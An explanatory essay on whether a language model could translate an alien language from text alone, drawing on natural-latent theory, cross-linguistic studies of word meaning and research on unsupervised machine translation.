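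Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by KL divergence, the usual measure, because 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view. But their concepts differ by a million bits, since Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty because he thinks there is nothing to explain. Both latents meet the conditions to within a billionth of a bit.

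Commenters doubted that this was a defect. One observed that a single clever brain experiment could decide between two theories and change how neuroscientists divide up the whole system, so a little evidence should sometimes change concepts a lot. The same commenter thought that two minds with slightly different training wouldn't normally differ the way Alice and Bob do here, and that KL divergence was probably the wrong measure of closeness. Wentworth and Lorell had themselves remarked that the two sets of predictions are intuitively very different. They also found other natural latents for the channel. With these, Alice and Bob still disagree about which value is likely, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for latents of this kind. They called the bound mediocre because it gets worse as the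 number of variables grows.

This matters for aliens, whose physics probably won't make exactly the same predictions as ours. A commenter on the 2025 post wrote that a theorem allowing approximate agreement would imply that even a much more capable mind would need concepts that map onto ours wherever its predictions were not much better. Wentworth and Lorell conceded in reply that the present theorems don't always hold when predictions agree only approximately. They said that they do hold in a version based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weighs hypotheses by the length of the computer programs that express them.

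### Aliens as Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice is a human physicist, Bob is an alien one, and the observables are two parts of a tank of hydrogen. Both physicists can measure the gas, and after enough experiments they will probably predict it almost equally well. The theorems then give good reason to think that an alien account of the gas would approximately contain the information in our word "temperature", even if the aliens' bodies, families and surroundings differ from ours.

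But the two species may not share the same observables. A species that navigates by echoes makes no predictions about the light from a bike, so the theorems guarantee nothing about "red". Instruments can partly help, since beings without eyes could build a light detector and record its readings. They help most with things that scientists measure. A commenter on the 2025 post noted that people often care about things that typical sensor readings don't come close to determining.

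Natural latents also may not exist. An exact one exists only if some function of one part of the data always equals some function of the other, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and the two parts are independent once that shared value is known. The heights of fathers and their adult sons are correlated but obey no such constraint, because a tall father can have a short son. Alice might explain the correlation by shared genes, and Bob by the father's height. Bob's explanation satisfies mediation, but nobody can work out the genes from the father's height.

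There may also be too many natural latents. Adragna points out that any group of dogs shares the information in "dog" plus whatever else its members have in common. Dogs with three legs and grey fur would therefore have their own natural latent, and it isn't clear which latents we should expect a capable system to learn. "Dog" covers far more of the world than "three-legged grey dog", which is a reason to learn it first, but that reason doesn't follow from the two conditions. *Condensation* presents a related theory by Sam Eisenstat that may help. According to *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents*, the theory provides measures for choosing among models with latent variables, and conditions under which two agents will or won't use the same latent variables.

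Another objection, from a commenter on an earlier post also called *Natural Latents*, is that the analysis starts from the fact that dogs are things and works backwards. The commenter found thermodynamics less circular because it began with the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at concepts such as entropy. People chose examples such as dogs because they already had the concepts, which weakens the claim that everyday concepts are natural latents but doesn't affect the proofs.

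### Two libraries as the data

A language model trained on English and Alienese observes tokens rather than gases, and the tokens of an English chemistry book are different observables from those of an alien one. The same difficulty arises within a single language. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* opens with the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car, when the first is a latent over parts of the marker and the second is a latent over parts of the car. Its theorem shows that a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of several distributions is also natural over each of them. An argument for Alienese would have to start instead with one latent in English text and another in Alienese text, and show that they are the same.

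One could instead treat everything humans have written as X₁ and the whole alien library as X₂. The proton-to-electron mass ratio would be nearly redundant, since a patient decoder could find it in either library. An alien fruit would not be, because human books contain nothing about it. By Theorem 1, a latent that explained every connection between the two libraries would have to determine the mass ratio.

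But training doesn't require the model to account for those connections. A model that works as two separate predictors treats the libraries as unrelated, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but training doesn't penalize this. When a commenter on the 2025 post asked about practical applications, the reply was that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused", about language among other things. Wentworth and Lorell want to complete the theory before applying it.

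### From a mapping to a dictionary

Even when every assumption holds, Theorem 2 guarantees only that a mapping exists. Suppose Alice sorts tanks of gas into cold, warm and hot, and Bob uses the same three groups but calls them 1, 2 and 3. Each of her labels corresponds to one of his, but there are 3! = 6 ways to pair them.

If Alice and Bob can look at the same tanks, their shared observations serve as parallel data, and they will find the right pairing quickly. One cold tank and one warm tank are enough, because the third pair follows by elimination.

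Now suppose that Alice has only Bob's notebook, with entries about tanks she never saw. If half of all tanks are cold, a quarter warm and a quarter hot, the label on half the entries must mean "cold". The labels for "warm" and "hot" are equally common, but the order of the entries might distinguish them. A tank that cools slowly passes from hot to warm before it becomes cold, so the label that usually comes just before "cold" probably means "warm".

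Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate "still need to do the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. In the notebook example, that work depends on assumptions that the theorem doesn't supply. Alice assumed that Bob's tanks are cold as often as hers. If he lives on a hotter planet, the most common label in his notebook may mean "hot", and a dictionary based on her assumption would mistranslate it.

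## How far common referents reach into everyday and cultural words

Temperature is a favourable case for matching concepts, because any species with instruments can measure a gas. A follow-up question in the LessWrong thread *is llm translation without rosetta stone possible* was whether the model could still match an Alienese string such as "z;0FK(JjjWCxN" to the English word "fruit" if neither language contained any microphysics or advanced mathematics. One reply was that its chances depend heavily on how similar the subjects of the two literatures are, and that leaving out physics and mathematics removes the areas where they are probably most alike. Another commenter thought that aliens might use their words enough like we use ours for the model to guess much better than chance, but wasn't confident that it would be highly accurate.

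Both answers assume that Alienese has a word for fruit. To a botanist, a fruit is the part of a flowering plant that holds the seeds, so tomatoes and pea pods are fruits. A cook uses the word for something sweet that people eat raw or in desserts, which excludes most tomatoes and perhaps includes rhubarb. Another planet could have fruits in the botanist's sense if similar plants evolved there, but the cook's category depends on human tastes and meals.

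In *Apples are not a “kind of fruit”* (1984), the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argued that many everyday categories are not kinds of thing. Some English words cover mixed collections of things or materials, and others, such as "toy", group things purely by function. Such a word will have an exact counterpart only in languages whose speakers use objects in similar ways.

Nobody can compare English with Alienese, but linguists have compared thousands of human languages. They disagree about how much vocabularies should differ. Asifa Majid, who studies language and perception, contrasts two views. Noam Chomsky suggested that concepts may be "virtually fixed" before a child learns any words. The other view is that vocabularies adapt to local concerns, as with East African herders, who have very large vocabularies for cattle.

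### Words with several meanings

One way to compare vocabularies is to look at words with more than one meaning. *From Text to Thought* gives the examples of English "funny", which means both humorous and odd, and Russian "ruka", which means both arm and hand. Linguists call this colexification. Speakers often use one word for two things they find similar, so if two meanings share a word in many unrelated languages, people in general probably find them similar.

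Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015), in *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, applied this idea to 22 basic meanings for natural things, such as sun, water, mountain and dust. They looked up each meaning in bilingual dictionaries for 81 languages from different families and regions, then translated the words they found back. The Lakhota word "wi", for example, means both sun and moon, while !Xóõ, a language of southern Africa, links the sun with thirst and daytime. Across all the languages, the meanings formed three clusters. One centred on water, another centred on stone and mountain, and the third and loosest connected earth with sky and included wind, fire, day and year.

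Youn and colleagues then divided the languages by region, climate, terrain and whether they had a written literature. They built a tree for each group, with similar meanings on neighbouring branches. The trees resembled each other more than chance would explain, and they differed no more than trees from random samples of languages would. In every group, "sea" was closer to "salt" than either was to "sun". Youn and colleagues concluded that the shared structure comes mainly from human cognition and language use.

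The agreement was modest, however. For every set of three meanings, the study checked whether two trees paired the same two as most similar. The trees for the Americas and Oceania disagreed on 56% of these sets. Chance would give 67%, since only one of the three possible pairs matches. Random samples of languages also differed greatly from each other, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of climate or culture.

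Liang, Xu and Ran (2024), in *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network*, built a larger network from 60 basic words in 61 languages, with 11,841 senses in all. Words for body parts and movements had some of the widest ranges of meaning or connected areas of meaning that were otherwise far apart. English speakers, for example, use body words for the foot of a mountain and the mouth of a river. Aliens without feet or mouths would have to extend other words, so a decoder who relied on the human pattern would be misled.

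### Words in similar company

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared how people use words for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They used Wikipedia text to represent each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that a program calculates from the words occurring near it. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists.

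Thompson and colleagues compared English "beautiful" with French "beau" by finding the 100 English words closest to "beautiful" and measuring how close their French translations were to "beau". "Colourful", for instance, had a similarity of 0.55 to "beautiful", but the similarity of "multicolore" to "beau" was only 0.22. They correlated the English and French similarities across all 100 words, did the same starting from French, and averaged the two results. A word and its translation would score 1 if their similarities to other words rose and fell together perfectly.

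Number words, words for times such as "day" and "week", and words for close relatives scored highest, between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "wind" 0.38, "dog" 0.37 and "water" 0.28. "Move" scored 0.14, and "branch" and "feather" each scored 0.12.

These figures understate how well the words correspond, because the method is noisy. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using two collections of text, the average score was 0.53 and "rustle" scored 0. Translators also have no trouble with "branch", whatever its score. But noise can't explain why pairs of languages scored higher when their speakers had more similar cultures, judged by 92 traits including marriage customs and ways of getting food. Culture, geography and the history of the languages together accounted for about 36% of the variation in how well pairs of languages aligned.

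This contradicts Youn and colleagues, who found no significant effect of culture or environment. Thompson and colleagues also found no relation with culture when they measured meaning by colexification, so the difference in method probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Dictionaries list a word's senses without showing how often people use each one, whereas embeddings reflect that frequency. Embeddings also explained 6.5 times as much of the variation in people's judgments of how similar Dutch words are to their English translations.

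Studies disagree on whether words for concrete things align best across languages, as they should if vocabularies simply followed divisions in nature. Thompson and colleagues found no such tendency, but Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. They used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and essays by 38,500 learners of English. In both studies, meanings differed more between peoples who were further apart in culture and geography.

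Thompson and colleagues attribute the high scores for number and time words to the tight structure of these vocabularies. "Five" has the same relation to "ten" in English as "cinco" has to "diez" in Spanish because both languages count in tens. Similarly, a twelve-month calendar fixes the relation between "month" and "year". Both systems are human inventions, though, and many peoples adopted them from their neighbours. Some Danish number words still reflect counting in twenties, and these align slightly less well with other languages than other Danish number words do.

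### Colours and emotions

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages draw their basic colour words from a common stock and add them in a partly fixed order. A language with only three such words would have one each for dark, light and red. Their early evidence came mostly from industrialised societies, so Kay and other researchers collected more. Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* describes how an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages named a large set of colour samples. In *Resolving the question of color naming universals* (2003), Kay and Regier tested these data and found that colour categories in different languages cluster around the same points more than chance would predict. The boundaries still vary. Russian, for instance, has separate basic words for light and dark blue.

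This clustering could be due entirely to human eyes. Garside, Chang and colleagues tested that explanation in *The origin of color categories* (2024) on four macaques, whose colour vision is almost identical to ours. A monkey saw a coloured patch, waited less than a second, then had to pick the same colour from four options. If it had a category such as green, its mistakes should have drifted towards the centre of that category. Human mistakes drift towards four centres in similar tests.

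After more than 209,000 trials, a first analysis suggested that the monkeys shared two categories, peach and teal. Using a more careful model, Garside and colleagues attributed this pattern to uneven spacing in the colour scale. One monkey seemed to have a category of its own, but the four had none in common. The researchers concluded that shared colour categories require something more than vision, such as language. Even aliens with human eyes might therefore have no word for "red", and aliens' eyes will probably differ from ours. *Mind Melds* points out that an alien's "blue" could extend into the ultraviolet, which no human's does.

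Emotion words vary more than colour words. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, studied colexification, the use of one word for several meanings, among 24 emotions in 2,474 languages from 20 families. Persian has one word for grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for grief and anxiety. The researchers grouped each family's emotions by their shared words, then scored how well the groupings of two families agreed, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average score was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours.

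Across the language families, whether an emotion is pleasant and how much it arouses the body still predicted the groupings better than any other features. Jackson and colleagues relate both features to the processes that keep a body in balance. Alien organisms presumably also have to maintain themselves and avoid harm, so a word for feeling bad is a better candidate for an anchor than a word for grief. In a 1992 paper listed on the NSM Approach website, Wierzbicka had already argued that so-called basic emotions such as fear and anger are cultural artefacts of English.

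### About sixty basic meanings

Wierzbicka nevertheless thinks that all human languages share a small core. She and her colleagues have proposed about sixty semantic primes, meanings so simple that nobody can define them in simpler words. The list includes "I", "someone", "something", "think", "want", "know", "say", "do", "happen", "good", "bad", "because", "not" and "part of". If every language has these, translators can put a definition that uses only primes into any language almost word for word, and they could build up everyday vocabulary from primes instead of from physical referents such as hydrogen.

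Some of the primes seem hard for any civilisation to avoid. Beings who write a hundred million books presumably have some way to express "say", "know" and "not". "I" is less certain, since creatures that share their memories might have no good counterpart for it.

Evans and Levinson (2009), in *The myth of language universals*, gave reasons to doubt that even human languages have such a core, arguing that there are "vanishingly few universals of language" in the strict sense of features every language has, and that languages differ at nearly every level, including meaning. Specialists in Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia, have disputed Wierzbicka's approach over how it expresses "part of" in that language. Number words have exceptions too. The psychologist Michael Frank and his colleagues reported in 2008 that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no word for any exact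 number, not even one. Its speakers could still match one set of objects to another, so they evidently didn't need number words to notice that two sets were equal.

A strong tendency among known languages may be enough for a translator. Even if a few of them have no word for "two", an unknown human language probably has one. Alienese isn't a sample from the same population, so guessing that it has the word requires a reason that also applies to aliens.

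### What human agreement says about aliens

Agreement among humans probably overstates how far aliens would agree with us, because people share bodies, senses and a planet, and their ancestors have traded, married and fought with their neighbours for thousands of years. Disagreement among humans is more informative. If people with the same bodies on the same planet differ over what "grief" means, the world alone doesn't fix its meaning, and we have little reason to expect aliens to share the English concept.

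Recent work ties agreement between human languages closely to human biology. Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, compared about a thousand concepts in 53 languages. They described each word by its closeness to 13 dimensions that neuroscientists have linked to human brain activity, including colour, taste, smell, touch, number, emotion and social life. On these dimensions, the average agreement between two languages was 0.63 on a scale derived from correlations, compared with 0.33 when they compared words by their nearest neighbours, as Thompson and colleagues had done. Random sets of 13 dimensions did as well as these 13 only about one time in 200. A species with no sense of taste or smell would lack part of the basis for this agreement.

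Fu and colleagues also found that differences in climate correlated with differences in meaning, even after they controlled for geography, culture and the relatedness of the languages. Climate affects which distinctions people need to make. *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* cites a large analysis in which languages with a single word for snow and ice tended to come from warmer countries. The differences in climate and terrain between human societies are small compared with those between Earth and an unfamiliar planet.

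Language might add to these differences. According to the linguistic relativity (or Sapir-Whorf) hypothesis, the language people speak influences how they think and perceive. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* describes the debate about it as still open. Translators have to deal with the differences in vocabulary whether or not the hypothesis is true. If it is true, aliens who grew up with Alienese might find some human distinctions harder to notice, which would make those distinctions harder to explain to them.

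Some regularities in word meaning may have causes that aliens share. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) attributes many properties that word meanings have across languages to pressure for words to be easy to learn and efficient for communication. Any species with limited memory and a lot to say would face the same pressures. Minsky similarly expected limited resources to push minds towards similar ideas.

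*Symmetry in category systems across languages* (Kemp, 2026) examined 157 systems of words like "yesterday" and "tomorrow". The most common kind had five words, covering today and two days on either side. Among 1,172 systems of words for siblings, those with two or four words outnumbered those with three, because languages tend to treat older and younger, or male and female, alike. Symmetrical systems are simpler and so easier to remember, and aliens may well favour them for the same reason. This could help a decoder guess how many words belong to a system, but it would be little help in working out what they mean, since aliens with a single sex could have a symmetrical set of kinship terms without a word for "uncle".

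### Ten words, from "two" to "blasphemy"

This table orders words roughly from least to most dependent on human bodies and customs. The last column gives the best translation into Alienese we could reasonably expect, whether a single word, a paraphrase or an explanation that teaches a new concept.

| English word | What aliens would need for an equivalent | Best translation to expect |
|---|---|---|
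| two | A habit of counting separate things | One word |
| hydrogen | Chemistry, or a name for a light gas that burns | One word |
| water | Regular contact with H₂O as a liquid | One word, or a paraphrase such as "melted H₂O" on a cold planet |
| death | Individual bodies that stop working for good | One word, with some differences at the edges |
| fruit | Organisms that feed others and so spread their seeds | A paraphrase for the botanist's sense, an explanation for the cook's |
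| red | Similar eyes, and a similar way of grouping colours | A paraphrase using wavelengths, with some loss |
| uncle | Two sexes, and families that keep track of siblings | A paraphrase, "brother of a parent" |
| money | Property, and exchange between individuals | One word if they use money, otherwise an explanation |
| Thursday | The same seven-day week | An explanation of the week, then a paraphrase |
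| blasphemy | Something sacred, and limits on what one may say about it | An explanation, unless they have a similar religion |

"Death" is a good candidate for an anchor, but a cell that divides in two also stops existing as one individual, without leaving a corpse. Intelligent beings that reproduced this way might use one word for both dying and dividing, or they might regard dividing as survival. A translator would then sometimes have to replace "death" with a short description.

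A translator can define "red" as describing things that mostly reflect light with wavelengths from about 620 to 750 nanometres. This definition would let an alien with a light detector sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. It doesn't match human usage exactly, because people call a tomato red in both sunlight and shade, although different light reaches their eyes. It also leaves out what red looks like, but people blind from birth don't know that either, and they still learn from conversation that blood is red and that red can be a warning.

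English "uncle" covers a father's brother, a mother's brother and usually an aunt's husband. Latin had separate words for the first two, "patruus" and "avunculus". If "uncle" were translated for aliens only as "brother of a parent", they would be puzzled by an uncle who had married into the family. The paraphrase also assumes the aliens have a word for "brother". If they have only one sex, the closest translation without an explanation is "sibling of a parent".

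Thompson and colleagues found that words for time are among the best aligned across human languages, but "Thursday" would align poorly with an alien language, because the seven-day week follows no astronomical cycle and aliens have no reason to have invented it. Once they understood "day" and "seven", they could learn from human calendars that Thursday comes after Wednesday. To find out which days were Thursdays, they would need one dated event, such as the solar eclipse of Thursday 20 April 2023. They could calculate when that happened if they knew the motions of the Earth and Moon.

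To explain "blasphemy", one may first need to explain the sacred, insult and perhaps a god who can hear. Existing work on religious and moral vocabulary can make such words look easier to translate than they are. *Semantic convergence in culturally loaded text translation by Large Language Models* compared how different models translated sentences about 20 Confucian concepts into English. The average similarity between their translations ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 and tended to be lower for more abstract concepts. Yet "ren", usually translated as "benevolence", was among the most consistent, even though scholars have argued for generations over how to translate it. The models may agree mainly because they were all trained on the same earlier translations, and Alienese has no earlier translations to train on.

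Alienese will have its own "Thursday" and "blasphemy", and an English translator will have the same trouble with them from the other side.

### What an explanation of money conveys

One could reply that cultural words depend on physical and social facts, which a translator can describe. If aliens have no money, we can tell them what people do with coins.

A purely physical description won't work. Coins, banknotes, cowrie shells and numbers in a bank's computer have no physical property in common that other objects lack. A perfect forgery could match a genuine banknote atom for atom and still not be legal money. The philosopher John Searle called such matters institutional facts, because a piece of paper counts as money only as long as people collectively treat it as money. The explanation therefore has to describe people's expectations, for example like this:

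> Humans own things, and often want things that other humans own. To get them, they use tokens that few humans want for their own sake. A baker gives a stranger bread for tokens because she expects other strangers to accept the tokens for things she wants. Humans also save tokens and use them to compare how much things are worth.

An alien who understood this could work out that some people will steal or forge tokens, because having more of them lets people get more of what they want. If everybody has twice as many tokens and there is no more bread than before, the baker will probably ask for more tokens per loaf. If people come to expect others to refuse the tokens, they will refuse them too, and the tokens will become worthless. The explanation doesn't depend on the tokens being metal or paper, so it also covers a bank transfer.

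Suppose the alien reads "He married her for money" in a novel. If we replace "money" with the explanation, the sentence becomes "He married her to get tokens that strangers accept in exchange for goods." This is accurate, but the alien wouldn't learn from it that the narrator is criticising the husband. The alien also wouldn't understand why a dinner guest would offend the host by leaving payment on the table, when doing the same in a restaurant would be polite. The passage above describes what money does in a market, but much of what people write about money concerns places where they think it doesn't belong.

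The translator can explain those attitudes too, but the explanation will involve marriage, friendship and insult, which may need explanations of their own. Every step seems possible to explain, but the chain is long, and people learn most of it through many years of examples, much as Kuhn's students learn "force". We shouldn't expect a translation to achieve more understanding than people have among themselves. An alien might never know how it feels to worry about next month's rent, but some wealthy English speakers don't know either, and they still understand the word "rent".

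The explanation also relies on words such as "own", "want" and "expect". Suppose the aliens live in colonies whose members share everything and never compete with each other. They would first need to learn what property is, and might then learn how money works without wanting to use it.

In this example, a human who knows about money explains it to aliens who don't. No alien in the thought experiment explains alien customs to humans, so a model would have to work out an explanation of a custom from how alien authors use the word for it.

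## Whether text alone contains enough to find the translation

Codebreakers can read a secret message without a dictionary by using patterns in the text to work out what its symbols stand for. In a substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter with a fixed symbol. About one letter in eight of ordinary English is an "e", so the most common symbol in a long message probably stands for "e". The Baghdad scholar Al-Kindi described this method, called frequency analysis, in the ninth century. Because "n", "s", "h" and "r" each make up 6 or 7% of English letters, codebreakers need to look at neighbouring letters to tell them apart. For instance, "h" often follows "t", but "n" hardly ever does.

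There are 26! ways to match 26 symbols to 26 letters, so picking the right match, or key, takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88 bits of information. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how to estimate how much text supplies this information. A letter could carry 4.7 bits if every string of letters were equally likely, but in English it carries only about 1.5, because most strings are gibberish. The other 3.2 bits per letter help rule out wrong keys, which nearly always produce gibberish. A message of 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters should therefore have only one sensible solution.

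A dictionary is a much longer key, since matching 100,000 Alienese words one to one with 100,000 English words takes about 1.5 million bits. A library of 13 trillion tokens contains far more information than that. But Shannon's calculation assumes that the codebreaker knows which language the hidden message is in and can recognise a sensible sentence. Nobody knows what sensible Alienese looks like in English. The size of the library therefore matters less than how much of its content helps to choose between dictionaries.

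### Words as points in space

Word counts are less helpful than letter counts. "The" is the commonest word in English, but Russian has no equivalent, and German divides its uses among "der", "die", "das" and other forms. The company that words keep is a better guide, and embeddings, the lists of numbers that Thompson and colleagues used to compare vocabularies, record it. As Conneau, Lample and colleagues explain in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), one common way to calculate embeddings amounts to compressing a table with an entry for every word w and every context word c:

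log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ].

The entry is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. "Hydrogen" and "oxygen" have a high entry in English because water contains both and chemists write about water. French chemists also write about water, so "hydrogène" and "oxygène" have a high entry in French.

If each list of numbers gives the position of a point, words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. Suppose "hydrogen" lies 3 units from "oxygen" and 4 from "helium", and "oxygen" and "helium" lie 5 units apart. Suppose also that three Alienese words form a triangle with the same side lengths. The two triangles match in only one way, which gives three translations without a dictionary. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of points, but a rotation still preserves all the distances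 between the points.

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that word embeddings form similar shapes even in languages as distant as English and Vietnamese. They used 5,000 known word pairs to learn a mapping from one language to the other. Conneau and colleagues found a rotation without any known pairs. They trained one program to rotate the first language's embeddings and another to tell the rotated embeddings from those of the second language. Training pushed the first program towards a rotation that made the two sets hard to distinguish.

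They then refined it. They collected common words that were each other's nearest neighbours after the rotation, and treated these as a provisional dictionary. If the columns of X are the vectors of the words from one language, and those of Y are the vectors of their provisional translations, the improved rotation W is the one that minimises

‖WX − Y‖.

A better rotation gives a better dictionary, which can be used to calculate another rotation.

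The program had to pick a correct translation for each of 1,500 test words from 200,000 candidates. From English to Spanish it was right 81.7% of the time, slightly more often than a method that started from a 5,000-word dictionary (81.4%). It did worse than that method from English to Russian (44.0% compared with 51.7%) and from English to Chinese (32.5% compared with 42.7%).

Translation can also be learned without training two programs against each other. *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes a method that compares how similar each word is to all the others in its own language and uses those patterns to make a first dictionary. Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, started from a rough statistical match and improved it step by step. They observed that such matching works if the two sets of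 points are similar enough, a condition Alienese might not meet.

### From a dictionary to sentences

Word-by-word translation gets word order wrong and ignores context. Researchers solved much of this problem with back-translation, which creates artificial parallel data. A weak model translates genuine English sentences into clumsy French. Training then teaches the model to recover the original English from the clumsy French, so it learns to write good English from imperfect input. The same procedure starting from genuine French improves translation into French, and the cycle repeats with better translations each time. The model also learns word order by restoring sentences with some words deleted or moved.

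Two groups published translators of this kind in late 2017. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017) trained a model to reconstruct sentences in both languages from one shared internal code. The model scored 32.8 BLEU on image captions and 15.1 on a standard English–French test. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) reached 15.56 on a French-to-English test, and 21.81 with 100,000 translated sentences added. The next year, *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) reported 28.1 for English–French. *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2019) scored 22.5 from English to German, half a point more than the winner of a 2014 competition for systems that learned from translations.

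Back-translation can't detect a consistently wrong dictionary. A model that translates "left" as "droite" and "right" as "gauche", then reverses the same swap when translating back, recovers every original sentence. Only comparison with genuine French text can reveal the mistake, and only if that text uses "droite" in places where the swapped translations don't.

These results also come from favourable conditions. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Initialized by Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) warns that supposedly separate text collections can cover similar content and may even include human translations. Similar content makes a large difference. When Conneau and colleagues switched from general web text to Wikipedia, accuracy from English to Italian rose from 45.1% to 66.2%. They also changed how they calculated the embeddings, but attributed most of the gain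 to the text. They suspected that words co-occur in similar patterns in different languages' Wikipedias.

### Where the method failed

The approach assumes that two languages have nearly the same pattern of neighbouring words. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić tested this in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018). They took the ten most common English nouns on Wikipedia, linked each to its nearest neighbour, and did the same with the German translations. The resulting graphs differed. When they tried ten random samples of frequent nouns in English and Spanish, the graphs matched in only one.

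They then applied the method of Conneau and colleagues to more languages. Its accuracy from English was 82% for Spanish, 45% for Hungarian and 33% for Turkish, but less than 0.1% for Finnish, Estonian and Greek. Using a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words, far larger than the original one, did not help. Using words spelled identically in both languages as a hint raised accuracy for these three languages to between 28% and 43%. Without any hint, about one run in ten did as well as Turkish when only the random starting point changed.

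The texts evidently held useful information that the program usually missed. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, traced similar failures, such as 0% for English–Japanese, to a first alignment too poor for later rounds to improve. The failures show that a program can have the information and still find almost nothing, so they don't show that the text contains too little to find a translation.

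*When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (Kim, Graça and Ney, 2020) compared whole-sentence translation by models trained with and without example translations. The table gives their BLEU scores for translation into English.

| Source language | Without translations | With translations |
|---|---|---|
| German | 23.8 | 39.5 |
| Russian | 12.0 | 29.1 |
| Chinese | 1.5 | 26.2 |
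| Kazakh | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| Gujarati | 0.6 | 9.9 |

More text helped little. With a million German and a million English sentences, the model came within about 2 points of its score with 100 million of each. Training on just 50,000 translated sentences, supplemented with back-translation, gave a better score than the 100 million per language without translations. Kim and colleagues kept the size of their model fixed, and it was very small by current standards, so a larger one might have made better use of the extra text. Like Søgaard and colleagues, they also found much worse results when the texts in the two languages came from different subject areas. That is worrying for Alienese, whose writers may share little with us beyond a few sciences.

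By 2026 the method of rotation and back-translation is mostly of historical interest for ordinary translation. Large language models now do much of this work, and their training text usually contains translations. They can also learn a new language from reference material. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* describes how Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers that is almost absent from the web. But the model learned from a grammar book, a word list and sentences paired with translations, and Alienese has none of these.

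Researchers still pursue unsupervised alignment where nobody can supply paired examples. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) applies it to the codes that artificial agents develop among themselves. vec2vec, a method from the same year, aligns the embeddings of different text models. Another group hopes to translate sperm whale clicks.

### A theory of translation without a dictionary

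Whale communication is unlikely to resemble English text, so in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked what a translator could learn without assuming that two languages have similar structure or cover similar subjects. They define a correct translation as the one a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both English and whale would give. If English has no words for what a whale communicates, she might just say "something about echolocation". The translator's goal is to match her translations as often as possible.

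The theory replaces parallel data with a prior, which assigns each possible English translation a probability based on its plausibility. A language model can supply this prior. For example, GPT-3 gave "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of "I just ate a giant squid". When the text began with "A sperm whale said:", it gave the squid sentence more than 5,000 times the probability of the cheeseburger sentence.

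Suppose there is a collection of candidate translators, each a complete set of rules for turning whale text into English. The learner applies every candidate to all the recorded texts x₁, …, x_m, multiplies the plausibilities of the resulting translations, and keeps the candidate with the highest product. Because each candidate applies the same rules to every text, a large number of texts gives a wrong one many chances to produce an implausible translation. For example, a translator that turned every "reef" into "ocean basin" would produce fluent sentences, but it would eventually place crowds of sea turtles in the deep ocean, where there are none.

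To measure how well this works, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed two simplified languages. In the knowledge-graph model, each sentence states a fact that connects two words, such as which animal eats which. They illustrate it with four English sentences and three Welsh ones:

- sharks eat salmon; salmon eat herring; sharks eat sharks; herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals)
- bwytaodd siarc siarc; bwytaodd eog bennog; bwytaodd siarc eog

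"Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" is the only Welsh word that appears twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does, so "siarc" must mean "sharks". The other animal that sharks eat, "eog", must then be "salmon", and the animal that salmon eat, "bennog", must be "herring". There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to match the three Welsh animals to the four English ones, and only this one fits all the facts. This match also shows that Welsh puts the verb first.

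In general, the words are the points of a randomly generated graph, and the facts are arrows between them. With a probability of at least 99%, the most plausible translator has an error of at most

O( log n / (α² d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m) ).

The error is the fraction of source sentences that the translator gets wrong. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor, so it describes how the error changes rather than its exact size. The symbols mean the following:

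- n is the number of words in the target language, here English.
- r is the number of words in the source language, each of which has an English equivalent.
- d is the average number of facts per word. In the full theorem, only facts that connect a word to other words of the source language count.
- α is the agreement between the languages, from just above 0 to 1. For each possible fact, the two languages agree with probability α, and otherwise each has its own independent chance of including it.
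- m is the number of source sentences that the learner has seen.

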